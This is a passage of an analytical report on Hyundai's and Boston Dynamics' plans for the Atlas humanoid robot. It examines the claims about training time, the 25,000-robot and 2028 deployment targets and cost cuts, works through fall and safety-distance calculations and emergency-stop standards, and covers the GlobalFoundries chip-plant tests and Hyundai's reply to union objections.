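Hyundai and Boston Dynamics have not published a success rate, working speed or count of human interventions from RMAC. The center's opening shows that Hyundai is investing in the training, but not how well the training is going.

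The claim about training time is the easiest to mistake for a result, because Hyundai Motor Group (2026) listed it among the robot's capabilities in its January announcement: "Most tasks can be taught in under a day". That same week, Playter described a similar speed as something Atlas had yet to achieve, and in May the engineers who worked on the refrigerator lift still called one day an aim.

The companies may also be counting different things. An operator could record demonstrations in the morning and engineers could train a network overnight, which would loosely count as a day. That count would leave out the 50 or more hours of testing one robot would need to show 99.9 percent reliability. A factory manager would want to know when the robot can start work, which depends on testing, the slower step.

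Hyundai also made the 2028 date conditional. It will introduce Atlas through "process-by-process validation," starting where the robot has proven benefits for safety and quality. A few robots sequencing one family of parts in Georgia would satisfy that plan. In August, investors were hoping for more detail, but Hyundai only repeated the 2028 date, according to 김 (2026), in *'아틀라스' 상용화 청사진 제자리...현대차 "2028년 HMGMA 배치"만 재확인*.

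The figure of 25,000 robots comes from an investor event in Boston on May 18, according to Asiae's *Hyundai Motor Group to Deploy 25,000 "Robot Employees" at Auto Plants*. The Investor reported that Hyundai gave no detailed timeline there. Kia's chief executive, Song Ho-sung, gave the 2029 date for Kia's Georgia plant at a separate event the same day. Lee wrote in September that Hyundai would deploy the robots "over the next few years". According to the headline of 설's article, all 25,000 will be in place by 2028, but the text describes deployment in stages, which fits Hyundai's plan better.

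Some reports also confuse the number of robots Hyundai wants to be able to build with the number it will use. Nedelea (2026) wrote in *Hyundai's Atlas Robot From Boston Dynamics* that Hyundai would put 30,000 robots into its car plants by 2028, but Hyundai's announcement gives that figure as the yearly capacity of a new robot factory. At that rate, the factory could build 25,000 robots in ten months, so production would not be the main limit once it was running. The Korea Daily wrote in October that Hyundai had already built the factory, but a Hyundai official had told Lee nine days earlier that the group was still planning it.

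Boston Dynamics has offered one figure on progress toward mass production, saying in the September film that it had cut the cost of some components by 60 to 80 percent since the prototype. The effect on the cost of the whole robot depends on which components it means. Nedelea reported that Jaehoon Chang, Hyundai's vice chair, put actuators at about 60 percent of a robot's material cost. Cutting their price by 70 percent would lower the total material cost by about 42 percent, while the same cut to parts that make up a tenth of the cost would lower it by only 7 percent.

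Boston Dynamics also advertises round-the-clock operation, with a four-hour battery that Atlas swaps itself in under three minutes. A three-minute swap every four hours takes about 1.2 percent of the robot's time. If Playter's 99.9 percent referred to working time, it must exclude battery changes.

### Working near people

Factory robots usually work behind fences. Boston Dynamics designed Atlas to work without one, because a robot that fetches parts has to use the same aisles as everybody else. Brent Stubbs, chief administrative officer of Hyundai's Georgia plant, told Hansen (2026) that its assembly area has more than 300 robots and 500 people, in *Robots are everywhere in Hyundai's Georgia plant, but they can't do everything*.

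The product version of Atlas has an onboard system that detects people and vehicles. If a person comes within a certain radius, the robot pauses until they have passed. It also has padding and few gaps where moving parts could trap a finger.

Padding softens a bump from Atlas's arm, and pausing keeps a moving arm away from a passer-by. Neither removes the danger of a fall, because Atlas has to keep its leg motors working to stay upright, even when standing still.

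The product Atlas weighs about 90 kg and stands 1.9 meters tall. Suppose it topples stiffly, like a plank with its weight spread evenly along its length. The top then hits the floor at a speed of

v = √(3 g L)

where g is 9.81 meters per second squared and L is the height. This gives about 7.5 meters per second, or 27 kilometers per hour. The fall releases about 840 joules, and stopping it within 3 centimeters of padding would take an average force of 28,000 newtons, the weight of nearly three tonnes. A real robot would probably bend its knees or put out an arm, which should make the impact much weaker. But a fall is most likely when something has already gone wrong with its control, and it may also be carrying a 30 kg part.

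From a lean of 5 degrees, the same plank would take about 1.3 seconds to reach the floor, so somebody standing nearby would have little time to move.

### How much room the robot needs

The possibility of a fall also affects how far away Atlas should start to pause. A simple version of the calculation for robots without fences is

S = v (t₁ + t₂) + d + L

Here S is the distance at which the robot must detect a person, and v is the person's walking speed. The robot takes t₁ seconds to react and t₂ to stop, and travels a distance d in that time. L is how far it could reach if it fell over.

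Suppose Atlas and a person walk toward each other, Atlas at 1 meter per second and the person at 1.6. If Atlas reacts in 0.2 seconds and takes another 0.8 seconds to stop, the person covers 1.6 meters in that time and the robot about 0.6. The required separation, S, is then 2.2 meters, without an allowance for the robot falling. Adding its height of 1.9 meters to allow for a fall raises S to 4.1 meters and increases the floor area people must stay out of from about 15 square meters to 53.

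A larger radius is safer but causes more interruptions. If people make Atlas pause for ten seconds every two minutes, it loses about 8 percent of its working time. Boston Dynamics gave no figure for the radius when it launched the robot, so outsiders can't estimate the loss for a real plant.

The researchers in the September film stood next to the robots, well inside either distance. They may have switched off the pausing function for training, since a trainer could not record much if the robot stopped whenever a colleague came near. Either way, the footage is poor evidence of how Atlas would behave around ordinary workers.

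Workers will also need to know what to expect from Atlas. *Can man and (dog) robot work together?* (Van Brimmer, 2026) reported that the Georgia plant already gives new employees time to get used to Spot, because many are nervous around the four-legged robot at first. Atlas is much taller and heavier, and people may find it harder to judge how much space to leave.

### Safety standards for robots that balance

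An emergency stop, the usual last resort in a factory, cuts power to the motors. A robot arm bolted to the floor can lock its brakes and stay in place. A standing humanoid could still tip over if its 90 kg body locked rigid, and it would collapse if its joints were released. It might be safer for Atlas to put down its load and crouch before the power goes off, but that takes time and requires working motors and balance software.

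The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was developed mostly around arms that do not have to balance. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for mobile industrial robots that use active control to stay upright. Until such a standard is finished, a plant's safety staff and the manufacturer have to agree on what is safe enough, including how often a robot may fall and who may be nearby.

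For the first deployments, Hyundai could either keep people out of the areas where Atlas works or let them in and show that falls are extremely rare. Keeping people out would be simpler to justify but would give up much of the advantage of a robot that works without a fence. Letting them in would require a great deal of testing, because a fleet of 25,000 robots that each fell once in 10,000 working hours would have about 20 falls in every eight-hour shift.

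### The GlobalFoundries tests

On November 17, 2026, Boston Dynamics announced that it would test Atlas at the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries' plants. The tests will begin in early 2027 and will be the robot's first outside the car industry, according to The Korea Herald's *Boston Dynamics to deploy robots at GlobalFoundries' chip plants* (2026).

The two companies have not yet decided what Atlas will do there. The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026) reports that they plan to look for suitable tasks, work out what a real deployment would require and carry out some early training. They have not disclosed specific tasks or the number of robots, according to 凤凰网's *波士顿动力人形机器人首次进入半导体制造领域，Atlas明年在格罗方德工厂测试* (2026). The Korea Daily's headline and photo caption describe Atlas as already working in the chip plants, but the article gives early 2027 as the start date.

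Chip plants would test different abilities than a car plant does. iNews24 points out that they have strict rules on cleanliness and safety, and that their equipment and pipes stand close together. A robot that fell there could damage expensive machinery even if no person was near.

The announcement also included a 99 percent mission success rate for Spot. Two Spot robots have patrolled the utility level beneath GlobalFoundries' Singapore plant since April. They have walked about 900 kilometers and made more than 90,000 inspections. GlobalFoundries has also used Spot in Vermont for more than four years.

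Spot walks a route there and takes equipment readings, such as gauge values and temperatures. It handles no parts, so the 99 percent figure is not an estimate of how Atlas will perform.

The figure is also hard to interpret for Spot, because the reports do not define a mission. A 99 percent success rate would mean one failure in 100 inspections if a mission were a single inspection, but only about one in 5,000 if a mission were a patrol with 50 inspections that all had to succeed. Boston Dynamics and GlobalFoundries should define the term before they publish a similar number for Atlas.

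### Workers' objections and Hyundai's reply

Kia's union has asked for a dedicated body to protect workers' rights as AI spreads through the plants, 凤凰网 reported in October. Hyundai Motor's union was preparing to use a strike as leverage against deploying Atlas, according to a June headline in The Korea Times.

Hyundai argues that robots create work, and Chang said the company would still need people to operate, train and maintain the robot fleets. In its January announcement, Hyundai said the robots would take on exhausting and dangerous jobs while people trained and supervised them. Nedelea reported the same argument but expected at least some job losses.

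The reply does not address how many people the new jobs would employ. If one person could look after ten robots, 25,000 robots would need 2,500 people. Whether those jobs made up for the work the robots took over would depend on how much each robot did, and the first robots would probably each do less than a full worker's job. People who lost sorting work might also lack the training for the new jobs or live near a different plant.

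Hyundai has a separate reason to keep hiring in Georgia. It promised 8,100 full-time jobs there by 2031 as part of an incentive deal worth an estimated $2.1 billion, and had more than 3,800 workers at the end of 2025, according to Hansen. The Georgia plant could therefore introduce Atlas while its workforce was still growing. The promise does not cover jobs at Hyundai and Kia plants elsewhere, which are also due to receive the robots.
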